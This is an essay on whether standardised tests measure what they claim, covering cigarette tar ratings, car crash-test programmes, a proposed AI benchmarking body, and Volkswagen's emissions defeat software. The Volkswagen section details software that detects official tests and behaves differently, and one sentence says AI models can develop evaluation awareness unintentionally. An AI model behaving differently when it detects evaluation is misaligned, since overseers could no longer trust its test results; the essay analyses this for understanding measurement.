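The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, did not think this discredited the ratings. He wrote in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1983) that smokers of lower-rated brands still took in somewhat less, and an FTC witness had testified that even this difference could account for 100,000 early deaths a year. A smoker who did not compensate would also get tar roughly in proportion to the ratings. The company's consultant thought a proper cotinine study of every brand would need 40,000 people, so no better test was ready. Gesell banned the "1 mg" claim as deceptive but allowed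 "99% tar free", because consumers understood it only as a general claim of low tar. Measured by weight, "99% tar free" would be true of any cigarette with about 5 mg of tar or less.

The appeals court agreed that the "1 mg" claim was deceptive. However, Bork (1985), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, ruled that the order went too far by requiring the FTC's approval for any other test. The company could advertise results from a new method if it included enough figures on competing brands for buyers to compare them.

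Barclay probably deserved a higher rating, but the competitors' experiments favoured their own cigarettes. The apparatus enclosed the ordinary air holes on every brand, so smokers could not cover them as they might normally do. The experiments could detect little besides blocked channels at the tip. Gesell answered that Barclay had this fault in addition to any it shared with other brands. That was enough to decide the case against Barclay, but the evidence did not show that the other brands' ratings were sound. He also gave little weight to a study by Neal Benowitz, which found that smokers of low-nicotine cigarettes did not consume less nicotine. The government's reviewers later reached much the same conclusion as Benowitz.

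### Whether smokers became healthier

If the ratings had measured what smokers inhaled, such a large fall in them should have reduced lung cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001) examined whether there had been such a reduction.

The evidence conflicted on whether filtered and low-tar cigarettes reduced the risk of lung cancer. Many studies that compared smokers in the same period found less lung cancer among those who chose these brands. But the American Cancer Society had followed two large groups of smokers more than 20 years apart, and the risk was higher in the second group, whose cigarettes had much lower tar and nicotine ratings. It was still higher after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes people smoked each day and for how many years. Lung cancer deaths among white American men did not peak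 until 1990, and deaths among women were still rising.

The National Cancer Institute gave two reasons why comparisons between brands might be too favourable to low-tar cigarettes. First, people who choose these cigarettes often worry about their health, so more of them may later quit or cut down. Researchers who don't ask about smoking again will attribute the resulting health benefit to the cigarette. Second, researchers usually adjust for the number of cigarettes smoked per day. If a smoker goes from 20 a day to 25 after switching to a lighter brand, comparing them with other people who smoke 25 leaves out the harm done by the extra five.

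The review concluded that the evidence did not show any public health benefit from 50 years of changes in cigarette design. It also found that people who chose to switch brands appeared to compensate completely for the lost nicotine. R.J. Reynolds disputed this in *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake of 'tar'* (2002), and the cotinine study from the Barclay trial does suggest some reduction for the lowest-rated brands. But the reviewers had deliberately put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed a benefit, which was sensible because many smokers who might otherwise have quit had switched to "light" cigarettes.

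### Repeatable but not valid

A measure is repeatable if any competent laboratory gets the same result each time it follows the same procedure, and valid if it measures what people use it to measure. The smoking machine was highly repeatable, but it was not a valid guide to how much tar a smoker would inhale or which brand would give them less.

Defenders of the test said the FTC had never meant it to predict anyone's intake. The test ranked brands by having a machine smoke them all in the same way, and Pillsbury thought it clearly better than any other method available in 1967. This is a fair defence of the laboratory's work, since the FTC had said from the beginning that the figures did not measure what any human smoker inhaled.

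But the ranking was useful to smokers only if they smoked every brand the same way, and a cigarette that delivers less nicotine gives them a reason to smoke it differently. The ranking also depended on the machine's settings. In 1994 a Reynolds researcher compared two filters, one with rows of holes and one with rows of slots. With one tobacco blend, both gave 0.11 mg of nicotine under the standard procedure. With 50-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds, the filter with holes gave 0.53 mg and the filter with slots gave 0.67 mg, 26 per cent more.

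The FTC could have detected this problem while keeping a fixed procedure by adding a second run with larger puffs and half the ventilation holes covered. This run would have been just as repeatable, and a wide gap between the two results would have shown smokers that the low figure depended on gentle smoking. Manufacturers might then have designed cigarettes for both settings, but this would have been harder than designing for one.

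The purpose of publishing the figures also weakens the defence. Senator Warren Magnuson, who had asked for the reports to Congress, wanted to encourage smokers to switch to lower-tar brands, which he thought would improve the nation's health. The ratings could serve that purpose only if they were informative about human smoking.

### What the FTC knew and did

The FTC had known about the problem with ventilation since at least 1977. Lorillard pointed out that the machine's holder covered the holes on some cigarettes and raised their ratings. The FTC kept the holder because a change would have broken the continuity of its results and nobody had shown that a different insertion depth would better match how people smoked.

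In 1983, while the Barclay case was in court, the FTC asked for comments on compensation. The American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society wanted research into what smokers took in, followed by tests under a range of realistic conditions. Several manufacturers replied that compensation was irrelevant to the test. The FTC also considered replacing exact figures with broad bands, such as low and medium tar. Philip Morris and American Brands objected that companies would design cigarettes to fall at the top of each band. Peeler explains that the FTC found no consensus and changed nothing, partly because the evidence at the time suggested that lower-tar cigarettes had reduced lung cancer.

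The FTC closed its laboratory in 1987 to save money. The Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory, an industry body, took over the work using the same procedure. The manufacturers sent the results to the FTC, which published them, and Pillsbury checked the data and inspected the laboratory without warning. His checks may well have kept the laboratory honest, but they could not correct a faulty procedure.

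Companies meanwhile kept using the ratings in their advertising. American Tobacco advertised that ten packs of Carlton, rated at 1 mg of tar per cigarette, gave a smoker less tar than one pack of certain other brands. This was correct if people smoked the way the testing machine did. The FTC called the advertisements deceptive, and the company settled in 1995.

By 2000 the FTC was warning the public that smokers of low-rated brands might get as much tar as smokers of much higher-rated ones, but it was still publishing the ratings. It had proposed changes to the test in 1997, but the manufacturers wanted to keep the old method and the public health agencies asked for a broader review first. The FTC, whose expertise was in advertising, also asked Congress to consider giving the job to a scientific agency.

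The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008. In its Federal Register notice (2008), it admitted that the figures were "confusing at best" and that advertisements bearing its name undermined its own warnings. The four largest manufacturers had opposed the decision, and Philip Morris warned that each company would go back to measuring tar in its own way. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz complained that the industry had kept its research on compensation from the FTC for decades. That secrecy explains part of the delay, but Benowitz had published his findings in 1983.

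Philip Morris had also told the Supreme Court that the government required companies to advertise the ratings. The FTC replied that it had never required this, which was true, but the companies had agreed to advertise them only after the FTC proposed a requirement. Under the new policy, companies could still advertise tar figures that were not misleading, but they could no longer imply that the FTC endorsed the test.

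## Crash-test ratings for cars

A crash-test dummy stands in for a person, much as a smoking machine stands in for a smoker. Medical researchers took decades to establish that the smoking machine was a poor substitute. Crash-test ratings are easier to check, because governments keep detailed records of fatal crashes. Researchers can use these to see fairly directly whether people survive more often in cars with better ratings.

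### Who runs the tests

The US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) published its first results in 1979. NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, runs and funds it. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's auditors, NHTSA normally publishes proposed protocol changes and takes comments from carmakers and anyone else interested. Its policy is to change the legal safety standards before it considers changing the ratings.

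The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995 and can change its tests at any time. For the side-impact test it introduced in 2003, it built a barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV. It didn't include carmakers in the decision, but it told them and NHTSA before the test began.

Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. When GAO examined it, its members were five European governments, including Britain's and Germany's, as well as motoring clubs and consumer organisations. Each member runs or pays for some of the tests. The governments vote on changes to the protocol but cannot veto them, and carmakers take part in the technical discussions.

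NHTSA buys cars for its crash tests from dealers around the country, as a customer would, and chooses the base model with standard equipment. It concentrates on models it expects to sell well or that have changed structurally. It trusts manufacturers much more on electronic driver aids such as automatic braking. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) explains that a company can attest that its car passes the test, and NHTSA then puts a tick beside the model on its website. Euro NCAP used to let manufacturers pay for an extra test, a sideways impact with a pole, which could raise a car's overall score.

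### How a dummy's readings become stars

In NHTSA's frontal test, a cable tows the car into a rigid wall at 35 mph. Sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head and chest, and NHTSA uses data on human injuries to convert these into a probability of serious injury. It originally published the raw readings, then switched to star ratings for 1994 models after Congress asked for something easier to compare. GAO gives the scale NHTSA used in 2005.

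| Stars | Frontal test: chance of serious head or chest injury | Side test: chance of serious chest injury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| 4 | 11–20% | 6–10% |
| 3 | 21–35% | 11–20% |
| 2 | 36–45% | 21–25% |
| 1 | 46% or more | 26% or more |

Suppose the readings imply an 8 per cent chance of a serious head injury and a 9 per cent chance of a serious chest injury. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these injuries is 1 − 0.92 × 0.91, or about 16 per cent, and the car gets four stars.

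The frontal test crashes a car into a wall, which is equivalent to hitting an identical car head-on. Buyers can therefore compare frontal star ratings only between cars of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other. If a five-star small car collides with a four-star SUV, the small car may protect its driver much less well than the SUV does.

NHTSA's side rating left out head injury, although the test dummy measured impacts to the head. IIHS included head injury in its rating, and its taller barrier was more likely to strike the dummy's head. IIHS rated 27 vehicles poor in its side test, mainly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars, so a buyer who checked only the government's rating would not have learned of the problem.

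IIHS and Euro NCAP also have inspectors examine the wrecked car. Euro NCAP can deduct points if the steering column has moved far into the cabin, even if the dummy's readings show no injury, because a real driver might be hurt. NHTSA refused to do this because it considered such judgements subjective and hard to repeat, and many carmakers agreed. The FTC had also preferred a repeatable procedure when it tested cigarettes. For cars, adding inspection seems better, since a danger that an engineer can see can easily fail to show up in the readings from one dummy in one crash.

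Euro NCAP's own rules were too rigid in another case. The driver's seat of an MG 3 came loose in a crash test. Euro NCAP's *MG 3 receives four stars* reports that MG at first blamed the testers for failing to latch the seat, though they had checked it beforehand, and later agreed to improve the latch. The car kept its four stars because the scoring system had no deduction for a broken seat. Stiftung Warentest's rule that one serious failure can cap the whole grade would have prevented the car from keeping that rating.

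### Why the government tested at 35 mph

American law required cars to protect belted occupants in a 30 mph frontal crash, but the government ran its published tests at 35 mph. A crash at that speed releases 36 per cent more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Most cars should pass at 30 mph, so results at that speed would not help anyone choose between them.

Joan Claybrook, who headed NHTSA at the time, explained the political reasons in a speech forty years later, published by the Australian road safety body NRSPP. NHTSA had just issued a rule on airbags after ten years of controversy, and Claybrook saw no chance of raising the legal test speed as well. Two of the agency's engineers suggested testing at 35 mph and publishing the results instead. A conversation with the president of General Motors in 1978 helped persuade her. She had assumed that carmakers tested well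 above the legal minimum to allow for variation in manufacturing, but he told her his company tested at 31 mph.

The programme had no budget, so Claybrook used money meant for enforcing the legal standard. NHTSA ran its enforcement tests at 35 mph. If a car met the legal injury limits at that speed, NHTSA could use the same crash for both the programme and enforcement. If it failed, NHTSA crashed a second car of the same model at 30 mph to find out whether the model was legal.

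### How carmakers responded

The first tests showed that small Japanese cars, which were selling very well in the United States, protected their occupants much worse than small American ones. Claybrook invited the Japanese manufacturers to lunch at a conference in Paris and warned them that she would publish the results by make and model. They were horrified and mainly asked when she would do it. At the press conference in 1979, they had statements ready about how they were improving their cars.

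American carmakers were angrier about *The Car Book*, a booklet in which NHTSA published all the results. After Claybrook offered it free on a television show, 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. Industry leaders went to see the Secretary of Transportation, who summoned Claybrook and complained that she had not warned him. She told him that his office had approved the press release, and he let the matter drop. This is Claybrook's own account, but the outcome is consistent with it. Under President Reagan, her successor stopped publishing the booklet but kept publishing the test results, and the booklet's author left the government to publish later editions privately.

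Carmakers resisted more publicly in Europe. Euro NCAP's first results, in February 1997, rated seven small cars on a scale of up to four stars. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars, four others earned two, and the popular Rover 100 earned one. Leading manufacturers claimed that the tests were too severe for any car to get four stars. The AA, a British motoring club that helped found the programme, recalls in *20 years of Euro NCAP* that the industry said cars would have to be "built like battering rams".

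Five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). Five months is too short to design a new car, so Volvo must have done the work before Euro NCAP published anything. The S40's result shows that the manufacturers' claim was already false when they made it, but not that the ratings had improved any car.

The Rover 100 is better evidence that ratings affect sales. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that its sales collapsed and that Rover withdrew it about six months after the results. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* also says the test drove buyers away. But the four rivals with only two stars stayed on the market, so a bad result did not always lead to withdrawal. The result probably hurt Rover more because its car was alone at the bottom of the table.

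### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

When Congress asked NHTSA whether its crash-test scores predicted deaths on the road, the agency's researcher Kahane (1994) studied head-on collisions between two cars. Both cars are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which driver was careless beforehand. Counting deaths per car would be a bad way to check the ratings, because fast cars popular with young men have many fatal crashes due to how their owners drive, even if the cars are well built.

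Car weight and the driver's age and sex still greatly affect the risk of death. If 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars collide head-on with 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, Kahane's formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women. He used the formulas to calculate the expected number of driver deaths in each group of cars if the cars were equally well designed, and compared it with the actual number.

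He found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars matched models that NHTSA had tested. In 125 of them, one car's dummy had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 g (56 times the acceleration due to gravity) and the other's had not. In the cars with the worse reading 80 drivers died, and in the cars with the better reading 74 died. The gap looks trivial, but the formulas had predicted 68.2 deaths in the first group and 77.6 in the second. Allowing for this, the risk in the better cars was lower by

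1 − (74/80) ÷ (77.6/68.2) = 0.19, or 19 per cent.

Other ways of separating good cars from poor ones gave reductions of 14 to 26 per cent, all statistically significant. The highest figure is probably a little too high, because it comes from a combined score whose weights Kahane chose to best fit these same crashes. He also picked the 56 g boundary because it produced the largest difference in a sample of about that size. But the result is convincing because it hardly depends on any one choice.

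Kahane also found that the force on the dummy's thighs predicted deaths about as well as the chest reading did, although leg injuries alone rarely kill anyone. He suggested that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. If so, a low thigh reading is partly a sign of good design elsewhere in the car, and a manufacturer that padded the area around the knees just to improve the score might save very few lives.

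Cars also became safer as their scores improved. Kahane's index of drivers' risk in head-on collisions, where 100 is average, fell from 119 for cars built in 1979–82 to 91 for those built in 1987–91. Over the same period the share of cars with a poor combined score fell from 49 to 9 per cent. Kahane did not claim that the ratings caused the improvement, and he warned that a particular model with a low score might still be safer than one with a higher score.

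IIHS has similar evidence for its own tests. In its original frontal test, 40 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS (2025) reports that drivers of cars with a good rating in that test are 46 per cent less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. For the original side test, a good rating is associated with a 70 per cent lower risk of death in crashes on the driver's side.

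The figure is much lower for the newer small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012. In this test only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths with the number of frontal crashes that police reported between 2012 and 2020. Compared with cars rated poor, the risk of death was 12 per cent lower in cars rated good, 11 per cent lower in those rated acceptable and 5 per cent lower in those rated marginal, so a buyer would gain almost nothing by choosing good over acceptable.

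Federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the study included every kind of frontal crash. IIHS had earlier estimated that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in the older test. If the whole benefit occurred in that quarter, a 12 per cent reduction overall would mean a reduction of nearly half in the crashes the test imitates. IIHS adjusted for the driver and for the vehicle's type and weight, but part of the benefit may have another cause, because cars with good ratings were newer on average and may have had other, better equipment.

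The organisations that run the tests produced all these studies and had an interest in a favourable result. This is less worrying for Kahane's study, because he set out his calculations in enough detail for others to check. The AA's statement that Euro NCAP has helped to save more than 78,000 lives is much weaker, because any such total depends on a guess about how safe cars would have become without the ratings.

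### The side that nobody tested

When the small overlap test began, only about 10 per cent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 per cent were rated poor. Carmakers responded quickly, and by 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which earned a good rating. But IIHS tested only the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger.

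In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran its small overlap crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) gives the results.

| Vehicle | Provisional passenger-side rating | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
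| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure held up equally well, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion into the cabin |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
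| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be due to chance or to the brackets that hold the steering wheel and pedals, which stiffen the driver's side. Neither can account for an extra 10 or 13 inches. With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that the Rogue and the RAV4 had different structures on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS suspected that their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal only on the driver's side. In the research paper on these tests, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) also found that some passenger dummies recorded higher forces on the outer leg than driver dummies had.

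IIHS also ran its older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a good rating. This did not surprise Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, because carmakers sell the same models in countries that drive on the left, where the older test is run on the right-hand side of the car. That gives them a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS had been running the small overlap test, and only on the driver's side. The older test is also less demanding, which may partly explain why the two sides performed alike in it.

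This was a much milder case of test-specific design than the ventilated cigarette. Drivers got better protection, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more models sooner. But buyers would naturally assume that a good rating applied to both front seats. In 2014, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States.

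IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. In the first group, 10 of 13 mid-size cars earned a good rating, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. Many had new passenger airbags, and Mueller said in The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) that some manufacturers "were paying attention" when IIHS said it might add the test. The next spring, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

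The same thing happened with the back seat. The original 40 per cent test used only a driver dummy, and carmakers fitted many of their improved belts and airbags only in the front, as FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners* explains. In 2022 IIHS put a dummy the size of a small woman behind the driver, and minivans, which companies market to families, disappeared from its list of award winners.

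Adding a test for each gap is slow, because years pass before the tester notices the gap and carmakers close it. IIHS could have discouraged one-sided designs from the start by randomly choosing which side of each model to test. That would have required no extra cars, but only half the models would have had driver-side ratings.

### When almost every car gets five stars

Ratings become less useful to buyers when carmakers succeed in raising their scores. In 2004 more than 95 per cent of NHTSA's crash tests resulted in four or five stars. GAO treated the rise in average ratings as evidence that the programme had made cars safer, but warned that the stars now gave buyers little information and carmakers little reason to improve further. NHTSA had also decided to raise the speed of the legally required frontal test to 35 mph, the speed already used for the rating, beginning with cars built after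 September 2007. The Consumer Federation of America complained of "starflation" in *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019).

A tester can make an old test harder, replace it or drop it, and IIHS has done all three. Its current side test uses a heavier, faster barrier that delivers 82 per cent more energy than the original. It stopped rating roof strength in 2022, when a federal standard already required roofs about as strong as those it had rated good. This was safe because the law prevented carmakers from going back to weaker roofs. In January 2026 it introduced ratings for protection against neck injuries, and only four of the first 18 small SUVs were rated good (IIHS's *News releases*).

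Each change makes older ratings harder to interpret. A car that was rated good in the 2003 side test may do badly in the present one, so a rating should include the date of its protocol as well as the model year. NHTSA carries a crash rating over to the next model year if the car has had no significant structural or safety changes. For driver aids, it lets manufacturers carry an attestation over from 2026 to 2027 models only if no hardware or software change affects the test.

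The American government has had the most trouble revising its ratings. Its last major upgrade applied to 2011 models. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add a rating for pedestrian protection and four driver aids, such as blind spot warning, beginning with 2026 models. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year because NHTSA had not published the test procedure for pedestrian protection, so companies could not know what to design for. NHTSA accepted this complaint in September 2025 and postponed the changes to 2027 models, though it offered early ticks for the driver aids. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the stars "a mere participation trophy" and objected to the delay.

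In August 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying a new crash avoidance rating by a further year and updated crash and overall ratings by a further two, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). The agency also wants to drop the rollover test with moving vehicles that Congress ordered in 2000, because the test has achieved its purpose, according to a summary by the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Dropping it would make little difference to the ratings, since the result could change a car's rating by no more than half a star. The test also did not imitate how about 95 per cent of rollovers happen, which is when a wheel hits something such as a kerb.

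Euro NCAP revises its protocols every three years. Euro NCAP (2025) announced its largest revision since 2009, which took effect in 2026. Cars now get a percentage for each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car must reach a minimum in every stage to get a given number of stars, so excellent crash protection cannot make up for poor crash avoidance. The testers also drive each car on public roads and give credit for physical buttons, because drivers had complained about touchscreens and intrusive warnings. Euro NCAP already scores systems that detect drowsy drivers. Under the proposed American timetable, NHTSA would start doing so with 2036 models.

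Star ratings under the new protocols do not yet differ much between cars. The BMW iX3 and Zeekr 7GT, the first two cars tested, both earned five stars (Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). In September three of the next four did too, and the fourth got five with an optional safety pack (Euro NCAP, 2026). Companies with well-prepared cars may have been keen to go first, so later results could be worse. For now, the percentage scores are more useful for comparing cars. The Zeekr scored 93 per cent for crash protection and the BMW 86.

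NHTSA's slower procedure does have the advantage of giving companies and critics a hearing before the rules change. Carmakers in Europe told GAO that they had received only six months' notice of expensive changes. But a car that scores badly in the first year of a new test can still go on sale, because a rating programme does not ban anything. NHTSA made this point when it rejected the idea that most cars should pass a new test from the start.

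### A crash-test institute for AI

The record of IIHS has led the law professor Kevin Frazier to propose a similar body for AI. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (2023), he called for an independent organisation that would keep developing new tests for AI models and publish results that ordinary people could use. He argued that AI companies hold nearly all the information about their models, so governments that regulate before they measure are likely to regulate badly. In a second essay, *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, published in The Regulatory Review, he added that American courts and politicians now obstruct ambitious new rules, while a private tester could start without a new law.

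The second essay also says the new body would require companies to submit to its tests. IIHS has no such power and has never needed it, because it can test any car on sale. Without that power, a private AI tester could test only models already released.

The new body would also be hard to fund. Frazier suggested that if a market for AI insurance develops, insurers could pay for the body, as car insurers pay for IIHS, or that the largest AI companies could endow a trust. The trust would have to be very well protected from its donors' influence. He also expected the body to have trouble hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more.

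Frazier acknowledged the most serious objection to comparing AI with cars. Car crashes are sudden, visible and common, and people broadly understand what causes them. Some harms from AI may develop over years, and even experts disagree about how likely or severe they are. Frazier still thought the comparison was useful, but the difference also makes AI scores harder to check. Kahane could check NHTSA's scores because a federal database recorded each fatal crash and the model of car involved. No comparable record links harms to particular AI models and their settings. Without one, an institute could publish precise scores for years, as the FTC did with tar, and not discover that the better-scoring models did just as much harm.

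The objection is weaker for harms that lead to insurance claims, such as data breaches. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995 because neck sprains were the injury drivers most often reported to their insurers. It could later check its ratings against these reports, and cars with good ratings had 15 per cent fewer neck sprains.

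## Diesel cars and appliances that behaved differently under test

Carmakers that reinforced only the tested side of a car still gave its driver better protection on every trip. Volkswagen went much further with the diesel cars it sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015. Their emission controls worked fully during the official test but only partly on the road.

### A test that every engineer could read in advance

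Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog. A company cannot sell a new car model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it runs the official tests itself and submits the results. It must also list every device that turns the emission controls up or down and justify each one.

The test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts 31 minutes, covers almost 18 km and never goes above 91 km/h. Using a fixed schedule makes the results repeatable, as with the cigarette-smoking machine, but it also means engineers know what the car will be doing at every second of the test.

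To check manufacturers' results, the EPA retested about 15 per cent of the groups of cars up for approval, most of them chosen at random, and invited the manufacturers to watch, according to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a guide to the American rules. Yacobucci (2015) told Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the agency also tested cars already on the road, but only a few dozen a year. Neither these tests nor the manufacturers' own checks of older cars revealed a problem with Volkswagen's diesels, because the cars' emissions were low whenever anyone ran a standard test.

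The EPA had good reason to expect cheating. It had accused Volkswagen and Chrysler of using defeat devices in 1973, General Motors in 1995 and seven makers of truck engines in 1998.

### How the software worked

According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the US Department of Justice when it pleaded guilty in 2017, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. Their supervisors realised that they could not build a car that met the new NOx limit and attracted enough buyers. The engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that recognised the speed schedules used in official emissions tests. When the driving matched a schedule, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it reduced them, and its NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

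Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the EPA's list of the signals the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. A senior supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

The software sometimes mistook ordinary driving for a test. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test. To detect tests, they also relied more on steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement. This test detection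 had to be designed deliberately, whereas an AI model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending it.

### Three cars on Californian roads

Researchers at the European Commission had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the legal NOx limit on certain road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted similar measurements under American conditions and hired a team at West Virginia University. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

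Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, two rented and one from a private owner. The team called the cars only Vehicles A, B and C, but American officials later identified the first two as a Volkswagen Jetta and Passat, and Yacobucci identified the third as a BMW. The team measured each car's exhaust with portable instruments as they drove it. Two of the cars also went through the official test on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator.

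The table gives average NOx emissions as a multiple of the legal limit, 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official schedule on rollers | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Los Angeles motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles city streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| San Diego city streets | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

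Apart from small changes, the Los Angeles city route followed the streets that American engineers had originally used to develop the official schedule. The Jetta emitted about 45 times as much NOx there as it had on the rollers.

Some differences between the road and laboratory tests were unavoidable, but neither hard driving nor extra weight could plausibly explain the results. The roads had hills, and with the instruments and two people on board, the Volkswagens weighed 150 to 180 kg more than the official test assumed. However, in a second laboratory test that demanded harder acceleration than any of the road routes, the Passat's emissions had been about 97 per cent below the limit. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower than in the official test, which includes a cold start.

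The researchers suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be set to conserve the fluid it used to break down NOx. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions. The study was informative because it tested the same cars on the road and in the laboratory. Laboratory tests alone had shown nothing wrong for years, and the road results alone might have been put down to faulty cars.

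They were also lucky, because two of their three cars had the software. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, said serendipity had played a major role.

### Sixteen months of explanations

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, before the team published them that May. It set up a group to answer the regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October Volkswagen employees told CARB that the high readings came from driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to adjust their software.

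To check the repair, CARB tested cars in the laboratory and on the road from May 2015 and found only a limited improvement, according to a briefing for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations"* (2015). That August the regulators told Volkswagen they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it could explain the emissions.

Supervisors then approved a script that would have kept the software secret at a meeting with CARB on 19 August. One employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA issued a public notice of violation on 18 September.

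The notice covered about 480,000 cars. After the EPA found defeat devices in larger engines, the American total rose to about 590,000, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Fortune (2015) reported that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The road measurements exposed the discrepancy, but an explanation came only under the threat of losing a year's sales. Questions alone had achieved little. In January 2015 CARB had asked Audi whether its 3.0-litre diesels had the same problem. Those engines also had a defeat device, but Audi employees denied the problem in March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

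### The gap that manufacturers could create legally

A car can do much better in the laboratory than on the road without any illegal software. European fuel figures are the best-documented example. ICCT (2016) compared new cars' official emissions of carbon dioxide, which closely follow fuel use, with their emissions in everyday driving. Real emissions were about 9 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and 42 per cent above it in 2015. At the 2015 gap, a car rated at 5 litres per 100 km would use 7.1. Less than half of the improvement manufacturers had reported since 2001 occurred on the road.

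The gap was still 42 per cent a year later, according to ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017). ICCT campaigns for stricter rules, but its data covered about 1.1 million vehicles in eight countries and came from 14 separate sources.

The European test was very gentle. The car averaged 33 km/h, stood still for a quarter of the time, and needed less than half as much power per kilogram as on any of the West Virginia team's routes. But the schedule stayed the same while the gap more than quadrupled, so its gentleness cannot explain the growth. Manufacturers had become better at using the freedom the rules gave them. They could legally choose favourable conditions, such as laboratory temperature and battery charge, within the permitted ranges. They could also fit technology that saved more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving. For example, a system that switches off the engine when the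 car stops saves more fuel in a test with so much standing still.

This test-specific design misled buyers about fuel costs and governments about carbon emissions. Investigators had no hidden switch to find, so the remedy had to be a better test.

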